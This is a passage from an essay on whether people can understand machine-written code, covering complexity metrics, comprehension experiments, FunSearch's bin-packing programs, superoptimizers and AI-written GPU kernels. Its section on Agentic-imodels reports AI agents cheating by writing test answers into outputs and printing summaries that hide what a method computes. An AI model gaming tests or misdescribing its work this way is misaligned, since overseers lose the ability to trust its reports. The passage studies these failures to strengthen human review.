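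None of the four measures depends on names. If someone replaced `pages`, `page` and `kept` with `x1`, `x2` and `x3`, the function would be harder to follow, but every score would stay the same. The measures do even worse on the pasted Breakout network. Its `act` function contains no loops or conditions, so it gets the lowest possible scores for cyclomatic complexity (1) and cognitive complexity (0). Only Halstead's volume would indicate a problem. If nearly all of the 20,486 numbers are different, they alone add about $20{,}486 \times \log_2 20{,}486 \approx 293{,}000$ bits to it.

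### Readability scores fitted to opinions

Another approach is to collect people's judgements of code and fit a formula that predicts them. Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer did this in 2010, using 100 short snippets and 120 human annotators, according to Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. Their model looks at features such as line length and the numbers of identifiers, loops, comments and blank lines. A common form for such a score is the logistic classifier,

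$$P(\text{readable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)}}$$

where each $x_i$ is a feature of the snippet and training sets each $\beta_i$ to match the annotators' labels. Later models use other features, including the visual pattern of the text on the screen and whether the comments use the same words as the code.

These models predict whether people will call a snippet readable, not whether they understand it. Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four short lines that fetch a web cookie and attach it to a request. The names are clear and every readability model would rate the snippet highly, but a programmer who does not know the library cannot tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might fail or return nothing.

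A readability score is itself a small learned component, and a research system that optimises its code against one may learn to write code that looks tidy without being easier to understand.

### Testing the measures against people

Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 measures with how well readers performed. Most measures described the code, while others described its documentation or the reader's experience. The 63 participants were mostly students, but 13 were professional developers. Each received up to eight of 50 Java methods, which came from ten well-known systems and were mostly 30 to 70 lines long. Participants could look up anything they liked, then had to click a button to say whether they understood the method. If they said yes, the website hid the code and showed three questions about what a name meant and what particular calls were for.

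In the 444 resulting evaluations, no measure had a correlation stronger than about 0.16 with any aspect of understanding, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The strongest correlation with correct answers was in an unexpected direction. Methods whose parts used more similar vocabulary got slightly fewer correct answers. Combining many measures worked somewhat better. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of correct answers, but they were off by 0.30 on average, or nearly one question in three.

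The study also gives a reason not to rely on reviewers' own reports that they understand a program. Participants said they understood the code in about 69% of evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they said they understood but then answered at most one question correctly, so nearly three in ten claims of understanding were false. In follow-up interviews with five experienced developers, one said a method was clear, then started describing it and realised they did not know why it contained a loop.

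Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, got a more encouraging result for cognitive complexity, which was not among the 121 measures. They combined data from ten earlier studies, including the one by Scalabrino's group, together covering 427 code snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Snippets | Correlation with cognitive complexity |
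|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand | 9 | 327 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 |
| Ratings of how understandable the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 |

Part of the difference comes from how the two groups analyzed their data. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results for each snippet before computing correlations, which removes the large differences between readers. In the data from Scalabrino's group, scores varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. The two groups also used different correlation coefficients, and a value of 0.16 on the one used by Scalabrino's group corresponds to about 0.25 on the other.

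Cognitive complexity therefore gives a reviewer a rough idea of how long code will take to read, but is a poor guide to whether the reader will understand it correctly. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people make up for difficult code by spending more time on it, which works only while they have the time. The snippets were also simple. Only two of the ten studies included any that scored above 15, the level at which SonarSource's tools start to flag code, so there is no evidence for that threshold or any other.

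Brain imaging has not yet produced a better measure. The last row of the table comes from a 2018 study in which 16 students worked out what 12 Java snippets would output while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. The researchers took reduced activity in certain areas as a sign of concentration. Higher Halstead scores went with more concentration, but higher cyclomatic complexity unexpectedly went with less. With 12 snippets, either result could be chance. Members of the same group later pointed out in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (Peitek, Apel and colleagues, 2021) that code metrics rely on simple properties of the text and rarely take account of how people think.

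More recent work gives no reason to expect quick improvement. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an experiment that had linked some code measures to understanding. It used the same code but tested Bachelor's students instead of Master's students, and it did not find the link. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) reports another negative result in its title.

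A code-only rule can still use these measures to sort code for review, for instance by assigning functions with high cognitive complexity to reviewers with more time. But a low score should not count as proof that anyone understands the code. The same applies to scores of structural erosion, which track how code deteriorates over many revisions, if they are calculated from these measures.

### How well people understand code that AI wrote

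None of these tests involved code from a modern AI system. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java method themselves and another with a chatbot's help. For a third method, they only read a description of what it should do. The experimenter then planted four faults in each of the participant's two methods and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, such as changing a plus to a minus or shifting a number by one. Participants had to find the faults without running the code.

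| Code | Faults found | Average time spent | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

People understood chatbot-assisted code slightly less well than their own. They needed more time per fault, though the difference was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.043$). At this scale, using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added about half a minute of reading.

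The bottom row is more relevant to a code-only rule. A person who reviews the output of an automated research system did not write the prompts, try out the drafts or fix the errors, so the code is unfamiliar to them. In this experiment, people reading unfamiliar code missed a third of the faults in a single method, even with its description on the screen. A reviewer at a company could also run tests, which would catch many of these faults, but would have far more than one method to read.

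Memory explains part of the advantage of having written the code. Participants said they spotted 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% of those they found in the chatbot-assisted code. Their ratings of their own understanding were only a partial guide. Higher ratings went with faster fault-finding, but 18 of the 33 participants who gave ratings rated their understanding of both programs the same.

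Heavy use of AI could also leave fewer people able to review code. In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

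How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and weren't randomly assigned, so more motivated participants may have asked more questions. The quiz also tested knowledge of a library, not of a particular program.

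Other experiments had mixed results. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 participants extended an existing program with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. With Copilot, their solutions passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2, but they understood the program no better. Oertel and colleagues mention a study by Alakmeh's group that found no major difference in comprehension between people working with and without AI. They also describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Students who used a coding agent remembered much less about their own code and what its parts were for than those who used a chatbot. This suggests that people understand less as they hand over more of the work, and an automated research system takes over nearly all of it.

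### Asking readers to predict the output

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists four common ways researchers have tested whether people understand a program: asking them for facts about it, asking for opinions based on it, asking how confident they are, and having them edit the code. Opinions and confidence are weak evidence because people often wrongly believe that they understand.

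Under a stricter standard, a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can consistently predict its result, a definition usually credited to Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo (2016). To apply this standard to code, an examiner asks readers to study a program and write down what it will return for inputs they have not seen before. The examiner then runs the program and marks each answer right or wrong.

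The choice of inputs largely decides whether the test is worth anything. For `keep`, most inputs are too easy, because a reader who knows only that the function "keeps long pages and removes duplicates" can predict the output without reading the code. Inputs near the edges of the rules are more informative. With a limit of 3, for example:

| Pages | Output | Mistake that the question detects |
|---|---|---|
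| `"abc"`, `"abcd"` | `"abcd"` | Thinking that a page of exactly the limit passes |
| `"abcd"`, `"abcd"` | `"abcd"` | Overlooking the check for copies |
| `"Abcd"`, `"abcd"` | Both pages | Thinking that the check also removes near copies |

The examiner should choose the questions after the research system has delivered the program, because a system with access to them in advance could write code that makes only those cases easy. Readers shouldn't be able to run the code or ask an AI, but this is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI did so. In a second pilot, after explicit warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to a platform that allowed screen recording. They also split the quiz across several pages because participants had been scrolling between questions to work out the answers.

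The readers should be people who would actually review such code, but not people who worked on it, since memory would inflate their scores. The test needs more than one reader because individuals differ so much. If ten readers answer ten questions each and get 80% of the 100 answers right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, so the true figure could easily be 8 points higher or lower. The real uncertainty is greater because answers from the same person are not independent.

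A time limit is necessary because people compensate for confusing code by taking longer. The limit should match the time a reviewer would have at work. Some inputs should take longer than that to trace by hand, so that only readers who have grasped the general pattern can answer.

Finally, the score needs a baseline. One group of readers should get only the description of the program and answer the same questions. If a share $p$ of the answers is right with the code and a share $b$ without it, a fair measure of what reading the code contributed is

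$$\frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

If the group with the code gets 85% right and the other group gets 70%, the code removed half of the errors, for a score of 0.5. A second comparison, using a program that people wrote for the same job, would show whether the machine-written version is unusually hard to understand.

Nobody can pass such a test for a complete training recipe, because the recipe's output is a trained model. The examiner can test parts of the recipe instead. Suppose a recipe keeps the step size at 0.0006 for the first 30% of a run, then lowers it steadily to zero over the rest of the run. A reader who understands this part should be able to predict that the step size will be 0.0003 when the run is 65% complete. The examiner could also ask which documents a filter will drop or what reward a grader will give a particular answer.

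Prediction tests can miss whether readers understand code that almost never runs. For example, a condition that changes the training data on one date of the year would not affect any ordinary test case. Planting faults, as Oertel and colleagues did, partly addresses this because readers have to notice a suspicious line instead of predicting typical behaviour. It also shows how often they raise false alarms. A thorough examiner would use both methods, but neither FunSearch's bin-packing programs nor the other machine-written programs discussed so far have been tested with either method on independent human readers.

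### When the reader is a language model

Tests with people are too slow to run on every candidate in a program search. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human reader with a language model. The system follows the pattern of Karpathy's autoresearch, except that the agent's file defines a method for predicting a number from a table of data, and the agent tries to improve two scores at once. One is the accuracy of the method's predictions on 65 datasets. The other is how well a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, can predict the fitted model's behavior from a printed description of it.

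In one test, for instance, the data follow the rule $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus some noise, and a standard method prints

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

GPT-4o then has to state the prediction for $x_0 = 2$ with the other inputs at zero. The correct answer is 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most, how the output changes when an input rises, or which input would produce a given output. The agent could see the results of 43 such tests during the search, and Singh and colleagues kept another 157 for after it ended.

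The agents found methods that were better than existing ones on both scores taken together. One of them, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the held-out tests and was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, an accurate neural network for tables that passed only 17%. The results did not depend much on the choice of reader, since GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 and 0.85 with those from two other language models.

Some agents also cheated by writing test answers into the printed descriptions, which their instructions prohibited. Their methods scored well on the 43 visible tests and much worse on the 157 hidden ones. This gap shows that hidden tests can catch this kind of cheating, and it is good evidence for keeping test questions secret from a research system.

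Hidden questions did not prevent a subtler problem. HingeEBM prints a simple formula but doesn't fully use it. For one set of data, the printed formula was

$$y = 1.9688x_0 + 0.5194x_1 + 1.5351x_2 - 0.1190$$

In the rule that generated the data, $x_2$ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. HingeEBM accounts for this bend with a second model that corrects the first, but the description omits the second model. With $x_2 = -2$ and the other inputs at zero, a reader using the printed formula would predict about −3.2, while the true rule gives −0.6. The description also labels the method "Ridge Regression", a standard technique that HingeEBM does not use.

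Singh and colleagues describe this separation between what a method prints and what it computes, and they note that agents arrived at it independently in several runs. The scoring probably encouraged it, because the comprehension tests used small artificial datasets while the accuracy score came from 65 other datasets. HingeEBM adds its hidden part only when the simple formula leaves enough unexplained, so it can omit that part on the comprehension tests and still use it to improve accuracy on the other datasets. A rule-writer can prevent this by testing readers on the same fitted model that is scored for accuracy, and by giving them the complete code instead of the summary that the program prints.

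Even an honest version of the test would not show that people understand the result. Singh and colleagues set out to build tools that AI agents can interpret, and they say it is unclear how well their score reflects what humans can follow. A language model can work through a 15-term formula in seconds. If models become much better readers than people, a search that optimises for model readers could produce code that models can predict but people cannot. The people in charge would then be relying on one AI's report that it understands another AI's work. Shavit expects this arrangement, and a code-only rule is supposed to avoid it.

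A language model could still be useful as a filter. It can test thousands of candidate programs overnight and discard those whose behaviour it cannot predict, so that people examine only a few. To justify this, a developer would have to ask human readers the same questions about a sample of programs and check that their scores agree with the model's. They would also have to repeat the check whenever they changed the language model or the search found a new style of program.

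Another option is to use the language model as a teacher. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should talk with a person, track what that person knows, and help them understand the model better, with the person's comprehension as the measure of success. The researchers warn that this may not suit high-stakes safety work in which the model might be deceptive. With code, an examiner can partly guard against deception by letting the AI explain the program and then testing the person without the AI. A misleading explanation would lead to wrong predictions, as long as the test cases reach the part of the program that the AI misdescribed.

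## Telling code that can be read from code that has been explained

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) analyzes FunSearch's bin-packing programs to check the claim by Romera-Paredes and colleagues that discovered programs tend to be interpretable. A careful reader can explain one program from its text. The other is only a few lines long, but the two specialists had to run it many times to work out what it does.

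### Bins, items and priority functions

Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. Operators of computing clusters face a version of it when they assign jobs to machines. In the online version, each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives.

Online methods usually use a priority function to score every bin with enough room for the item. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the earliest of them if several tie. Of the three textbook rules, FirstFit picks the earliest bin that can hold the item, BestFit picks the one with the least room left, and WorstFit picks the one with the most. All three open a new bin only when the item doesn't fit in any bin already in use.

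FunSearch searched for better priority functions in two settings. In the first, bins hold 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. In the second, bins hold 100 units and item sizes follow a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 45, which is roughly bell-shaped with an average of about 40. Herrmann and Pallez call the best programs for these settings c12 and c14.

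### c12, a list of thresholds

Here is the core of c12, with `gap` standing for the room that would be left in a bin after the item goes in:

```
if gap <= 2:    return 4
elif gap <= 3:  return 3
elif gap <= 5:  return 2
elif gap <= 7:  return 1
elif gap <= 9:  return 0.9
elif gap <= 12: return 0.95
elif gap <= 15: return 0.97
elif gap <= 18: return 0.98
elif gap <= 20: return 0.98
elif gap <= 21: return 0.98
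else:           return 0.99
```

An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves 50 units free in it, so an empty bin always scores 0.99. Scores from 0.9 to 0.98 can never be the highest, so someone could delete five of the ten conditions without changing any decision. The remaining rule has two parts. If the item would fill a bin to within 7 units of capacity, c12 uses that bin and generally prefers tighter fits. Otherwise, it uses the earliest bin that would have more than 21 units left.

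Suppose an item of 60 arrives and the bins in use have 75 and 90 units of room. BestFit picks the bin with 75, which leaves 15. No item is smaller than 20, so those 15 units will stay empty. c12 picks the bin with 90, which leaves 30, and a later item can still use most of that space.

The idea makes sense without the code. No later item can fill a gap smaller than the smallest item, so a program should leave such a gap only if it is tiny. This also suggests that c12 will do badly when there are few items, because keeping bins open helps only if enough items arrive later to fill them. Herrmann and Pallez offer this account as a hypothesis, and their results fit it. With 500 items, c12 used 2.0% fewer bins than BestFit on average, but with fewer than 90 items BestFit did better. The hypothesis also fits a 1984 result from Bentley and colleagues, who showed that BestFit wastes very little space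 when item sizes range evenly from zero up to at most half a bin, presumably because there are always small items to fill the gaps.

To check their reading, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a tidier program that applies BestFit to gaps of up to 7 and FirstFit to gaps above 21. It used exactly as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of 1,000 trials, and the difference was always less than two bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already observed in 2023 that several FunSearch programs use the fullest bin only for very tight fits, which is part of the same rule.

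### c14 and the neighbouring bin

c14 is much shorter. In shorthand, with `s` for the item's size, `c` for the capacity and `b` for the list of how much room each bin has, it does the following:

```
score = (b - c)**2 / s + b**2 / s**2 + b**2 / s**3
score[b > s] = -score[b > s]
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
```

The top line gives high scores to nearly full bins and low scores to nearly empty ones. The middle line makes the score negative for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. With these two lines alone, the program would look for an exact fit and otherwise open a new bin, which would pack very poorly. The last line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

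Nothing about packing suggests that a bin's neighbour should matter, but it does here. Suppose that an item of 50 arrives and two bins are in use, one with 80 units of room and one with 60. The final scores depend on which of them comes first:

| Order of the bins in use | First bin | Second bin | First empty bin | Next empty bin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, then 60 | −10.6 | −22.9 | 29.4 | 0 | Open a new bin |
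| 60, then 80 | −33.5 | 22.9 | 6.5 | 0 | Use the bin with 80 |

A reader can calculate which bin c14 will choose without learning why such choices save bins. Herrmann and Pallez therefore apply a stricter test, which is whether someone looking at the code could have predicted that it would beat BestFit. They conclude that c14 fails this test.

Complexity metrics rank the two programs in the wrong order. With ten conditions, c12 has a cyclomatic complexity of 11, while c14 has no branches and scores 1. Cognitive complexity ranks them the same way. A team that used either metric to choose files for careful review would pick c12 and skip c14.

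### Working out c14 by experiment

Herrmann and Pallez started from the formula, which scores a bin well if it is nearly empty or if the bin before it is nearly full. The preference for empty space resembles WorstFit, so they ran c14 and WorstFit on the same 50,000 items and compared each decision. When neither program opened a new bin, both usually chose the same one. The main difference was that c14 often opened a new bin when an existing one had room.

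They then looked at the bins that WorstFit would have used in those cases. Most of these bins would have had less than about 20 units left after taking the item. This led to a practical summary of c14:

1. If the item fills a bin exactly, use that bin.
2. Otherwise, if some bin has at least about 20 units more room than the item needs, use the one with the most room.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

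The threshold, which Herrmann and Pallez put at 21, does not appear anywhere in c14's code, whereas the number 21 appears explicitly in c12. The summary is also approximate. In the example above, the bin with 80 units has 30 more than the item needs, so according to the summary, the item should go there in either order, but c14 opens a new bin in one of them.

Herrmann and Pallez say that interpreting c14 took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments, of which they report only the successful ones. They conclude that the work was no different from studying a black-box algorithm. This goes slightly too far, because they got the idea of comparing c14 with WorstFit from its formula, and they could not have got it from the weights of a trained network. But everything after that came from observing c14's behaviour, which they could also have done with a network.

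Herrmann and Pallez also found a later program hard to explain, a priority function for the Weibull items produced by a system called Evolution of Heuristics. Its score depends only on the item and the bin, which makes it less opaque than c14, but it combines exponentials, a square root and a bonus for bins with more than four times as much room as the item needs (a comment describes this bonus as a penalty).

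### A simpler rule that packs better

The researchers' analysis suggested that c12 and c14 work for the same reason, and they turned this into a family of rules with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. The program puts an item into the tightest available bin if that would leave at most $a$ units free. Otherwise, it uses FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit to choose a bin in which the item would leave at least $b$ units free. If there is no such bin, it opens a new one.

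| Items | Best simple rule | Bins saved compared with FunSearch's program | Bins saved compared with BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | FirstFit version, $a = 5$, $b = 24$ | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull | WorstFit version, $a = 1$, $b = 21$ | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

The simple rule beats c14 by only about one bin in 800, so the two are practically equal for Weibull items. The simple rule is more useful because people know what its two numbers do. When item sizes change, someone can find new values in a few minutes on a laptop, whereas nobody knows which part of c14 to adjust. On a Weibull distribution with larger items, c14 did so badly that its results do not fit on the researchers' chart.

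Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) had already shown in *Beyond the Hype* how narrow these programs are. They compared ten packing rules, some designed by people and some by language models, on 12 benchmark datasets. On one of three measures, FunSearch's Weibull program was the worst on every dataset. Plain BestFit generalised better than all of the evolved programs.

The comparison on new distributions favours the simple rule somewhat, because Herrmann and Pallez chose $a$ and $b$ separately for each distribution but left c12 and c14 unchanged. They accept that a version with fixed values would be as specialised as the programs it replaces. They also report that if every item is smaller than $b$, their rule could use up to $c/(c-b)$ times the minimum number of bins. With a capacity of 100 and $b = 21$, that is about 27% more than the minimum.

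### Credit for the better rule

A defender of FunSearch can reply that the method worked here. Its search produced readable code, and two researchers who studied that code found a better rule that they could explain. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their study seems to support this use of language models, and that knowing in advance that something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. They would regard that help as informed exploration, not an insight supplied by the language model.

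They also doubt that the problem was hard. They found no earlier research on these particular distributions, most likely, they think, because nobody considered them important. A specialist who spent an afternoon on the question in 2022 might have found the two-number rule without any help.

For a code-only rule, whether reading the code produced the explanation matters more than who gets the credit. For c12, it largely did. For c14, reading gave the researchers a first guess, but they may also have been helped by c12, where the same principle is easier to see. A reviewer who received only c14 would have found it harder to explain.

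Few people seem to have tried to extract ideas from FunSearch's bin-packing programs. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of them mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the ideas in those programs, although several used language models to evolve new programs. This is weak evidence that the ideas were hard to extract, since researchers may not have cared about the problem.

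### Massalin's superoptimizer

Machines were finding strange programs long before language models existed, and people have explained some of these very well. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that looks for the shortest sequence of machine instructions that does a given job. It tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. An early version ran a full logical check on each candidate, which limited it to about 40 programs a second. The final version instead ran each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs, which eliminated nearly all of the wrong ones, and tested 50,000 a second. It could find programs of up to about 12 instructions in several hours.

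The best-known result is a program that computes the sign of a number, returning 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions) produced nine instructions for this, and clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no conditional jumps, which are the instructions that normally distinguish between cases.

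The number $x$ starts in a storage slot called d0, and the answer ends up in d1. The carry flag is a bit that records whether an addition overflowed or a subtraction borrowed.

| Instruction | Effect | $x = -5$ | $x = 0$ | $x = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | Doubles d0, which pushes its sign bit into the carry flag | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | Computes d1 − d1 − carry, whatever d1 held before | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
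| `negx.l d0` | Computes 0 − d0 − carry, which borrows unless $x$ was zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | Doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The code also handles the most negative 32-bit number, $-2^{31}$, correctly. Doubling it gives zero because its only nonzero bit falls off the end, but the carry flag is still 1. The `negx` instruction therefore computes 0 − 0 − 1 and has to borrow, which it would not do if the input were zero. This explanation covers a case that Massalin's tests did not, because the test inputs for this function ran only from −1,024 to 1,024.

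Massalin also found ideas that kept coming back. One is to turn a comparison into a mask, a number whose bits are all ones or all zeros. To find the smaller of $X$ and $Y$, for instance, one of the programs calculates

$$\min(X, Y) = Y + \big((X - Y) \mathbin{\&} m\big)$$

where & keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers and $m$ is all ones if $Y > X$ and all zeros otherwise. In one case the result is $Y + (X - Y) = X$, and in the other it is $Y$. A programmer who understands this trick can use it wherever a program has to choose between two values without a jump.

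Algebra explains another program, which converts two decimal digits, $H$ and $L$, from a format that stores them as $16H + L$. The program takes the stored number, removes $L$, divides by 8, and subtracts the result from the original three times:

$$16H + L - 3 \times \frac{16H}{8} = 10H + L$$

For the digits 4 and 7, the stored number is 71, and $71 - 3 \times 8 = 47$. A longer program for eight digits begins by applying the same steps to four pairs of digits at once. Someone who understands the short program can recognise these steps immediately.

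Massalin thought the superoptimizer was best used on small sections of a program whose overall logic a person had written and could maintain. This keeps the convoluted code in places where someone can study it.

### STOKE and AlphaDev

Trying every sequence becomes impossible for longer programs. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, used random changes instead. Their system, STOKE, gives each program $R$ a cost $c(R)$, which rises with its running time and with the number of wrong bits in its output. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises it with probability

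$$e^{-\beta\,(c(R') - c(R))}$$

where $R'$ is the changed program and $\beta$ controls how strict the search is. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from programs that no single change can improve.

For a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, STOKE produced 11 instructions that ran 1.6 times faster than a standard compiler's output and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. Schkufza and colleagues explain that the compiler's version splits a large multiplication into four smaller ones and combines the results, while STOKE's version uses a single processor instruction designed for the purpose. One line, `mov edx, edx`, copies a value onto itself and looks useless, but the routine needs its side effect, which is to clear the upper half of a larger storage slot.

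An automatic checker also proved that the new routine always gives the same results as the original, but the proof doesn't explain why the routine is fast. Comparing versions would not have explained the speed either, since Schkufza and colleagues say that no series of short improvements leads from the compiler's version to STOKE's.

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev built sorting routines one instruction at a time. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes training its neural network to play this as a game, won by producing a correct and fast routine. AlphaDev's routines sort three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five numbers with 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it only matched the existing 28. The maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library, which has several million users, adopted the routines.

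Mankowitz and colleagues found two reusable tricks in the results. In the routine for three numbers, one step used to calculate $\min(A, B, C)$. An earlier step ensures that $B \le C$, so $\min(A, B)$ gives the same answer and saves an instruction. They call this the swap move, and the same argument works for similar patterns in larger sorting routines. The second trick, the copy move, drops $D$ from $\min(A, C, D)$ where $D$ is never smaller than $\min(A, C)$.

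In both cases the explanation includes a condition that the shortened step does not show. If a programmer reused the swap move where $B \le C$ does not hold, for example with $A = 3$, $B = 2$ and $C = 1$, the move would return 2 as the smallest number instead of 1.

These examples show that code can be unreadable at first sight and still be fully explained. None of the three searches rewarded clarity. But the programs were short, people knew exactly what each one had to compute, and the explanations came from researchers who wanted to publish them. Much of the code that AI systems write now is longer, and nobody has the same reason to study it.

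### A kernel that OpenAI's engineers could not explain

In October 2026, Tangermann's *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* reported that OpenAI engineers did not know what their own GPU kernel did. Jordan Nanos, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, described this in an interview with Mansour Karam of *Fireside Alpha*. The engineers had scrolled through the code with Nanos and his colleagues. "You can go line by line and it's like nope, nope, nope," Nanos said, adding that the engineers clearly knew a lot about the hardware and the concepts involved.

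This is a visitor's impression, not a test, and the article does not quote any of the engineers. The article also cites a *Business Insider* report in which Jeremy Nixon, founder of the chip-software company Infinity, said something similar about engineers in general.

The kernel was probably for Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip for running AI models, rather than a GPU. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes a visit to OpenAI to test the chip. Its kernels resemble assembly code, and some are about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI had no kernel for the type of attention that DeepSeek's models use until it ran DeepSeek in SemiAnalysis's benchmark. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then wrote one without involving the kernel engineers.

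The engineers were therefore probably looking at code they had never worked on, as reviewers under a code-only rule usually would be.

Nanos argues that people do not need to reason deeply about such code, because the AI tests it and it performs well. This argument suits kernels because a slow, plainly written version can define the right answer, and a computer can compare the kernel with it on as many inputs as the developer likes. OpenAI also uses correctness checks and a tool that looks for errors while the code runs. A reward formula or data filter has no slow version to be checked against, because the formula or filter itself defines what counts as good.

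Requiring kernels to be explained could also mean using slower ones. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-generated code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. The developer would lose that advantage only if nobody could explain the faster code, and there is no sign that anyone has tried very hard to explain it. But the chip's design may make explaining it difficult. Shan and colleagues note that Jalapeño relies on fetching data before the program needs it, which is hard to reason about, and they expect Codex to find the best kernels by searching.

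Other companies work in a similar way. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Anthropic's model wrote almost all of the kernels needed to use a new AMD chip. Writing the kernels for one model's prompt processing took about three days, compared with up to 12 months for people.

### A checklist for explanation

A research system can attach a fluent description to any program, so anyone writing a rule needs a way to tell whether the description explains the program. The bin-packing study and the older cases suggest the following checks.

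1. **State the reason without the code.** "Gaps smaller than the smallest item stay empty" is a reason. "The program subtracts the previous bin's score" only repeats a line.
2. **Rebuild the program from the explanation.** Someone who has not seen the original should write a new version, and the reviewers should compare the two versions' decisions. They should decide beforehand how much disagreement they will accept.
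3. **Account for every line and constant.** Some lines do nothing, like half of c12's conditions, and others only look as if they do nothing, like `mov edx, edx`. For a tuned constant, the explanation should give its role and the range of values that work.
4. **Name the conditions that the program depends on.** The swap move needs $B \le C$, and c12 needs plenty of items and few small ones.
5. **Predict a failure, then cause it.** An explanation of c12 should predict that BestFit will win when only a few items arrive. Reviewers can test this in minutes.
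6. **Use the explanation somewhere new.** Massalin's mask trick works in other programs, and the two-number packing rule works for other item sizes.
7. **Record where the explanation came from.** If it comes from the text, it can cover every input. If it comes from experiments, it covers only the kinds of input that someone tried.

c12 passes most of these checks. The value 7 seems to be a product of tuning, since the simple rule did best with 5, but its role is clear. c14 is a harder case. Herrmann and Pallez can give a reason for its success and have used that reason to design a better rule, but their summary does not reproduce all of its decisions, and nobody has shown how its three lines produce a threshold near 21. They have explained why a rule like c14 works without fully explaining c14.

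A developer in this position should deliver the simpler program, because it packs slightly better and reviewers can understand all of it. When no simpler program performs as well, as may be true of the Jalapeño kernels, the developer should record the code as tested but unexplained and keep a readable reference version next to it. Reviewers would then know that they are relying on the tests. A code-only rule could allow this for kernels, but not for code that determines what a model learns or what earns a reward.

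## Keeping the amount of code within what people can review

Reviewers can work through a checklist like this only if code arrives no faster than they can read it. Most of the evidence on reading speed comes from code review, in which a programmer other than the author reads a change before it is added to the shared codebase.

### How fast people review code

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied about 9 million changes that programmers at Google reviewed between 2014 and 2016 in *Modern Code Review*. Google requires every change to be reviewed. One of its first employees, who introduced the practice, said the main reason was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Finding bugs was a welcome secondary benefit. A code-only rule has a similar purpose.

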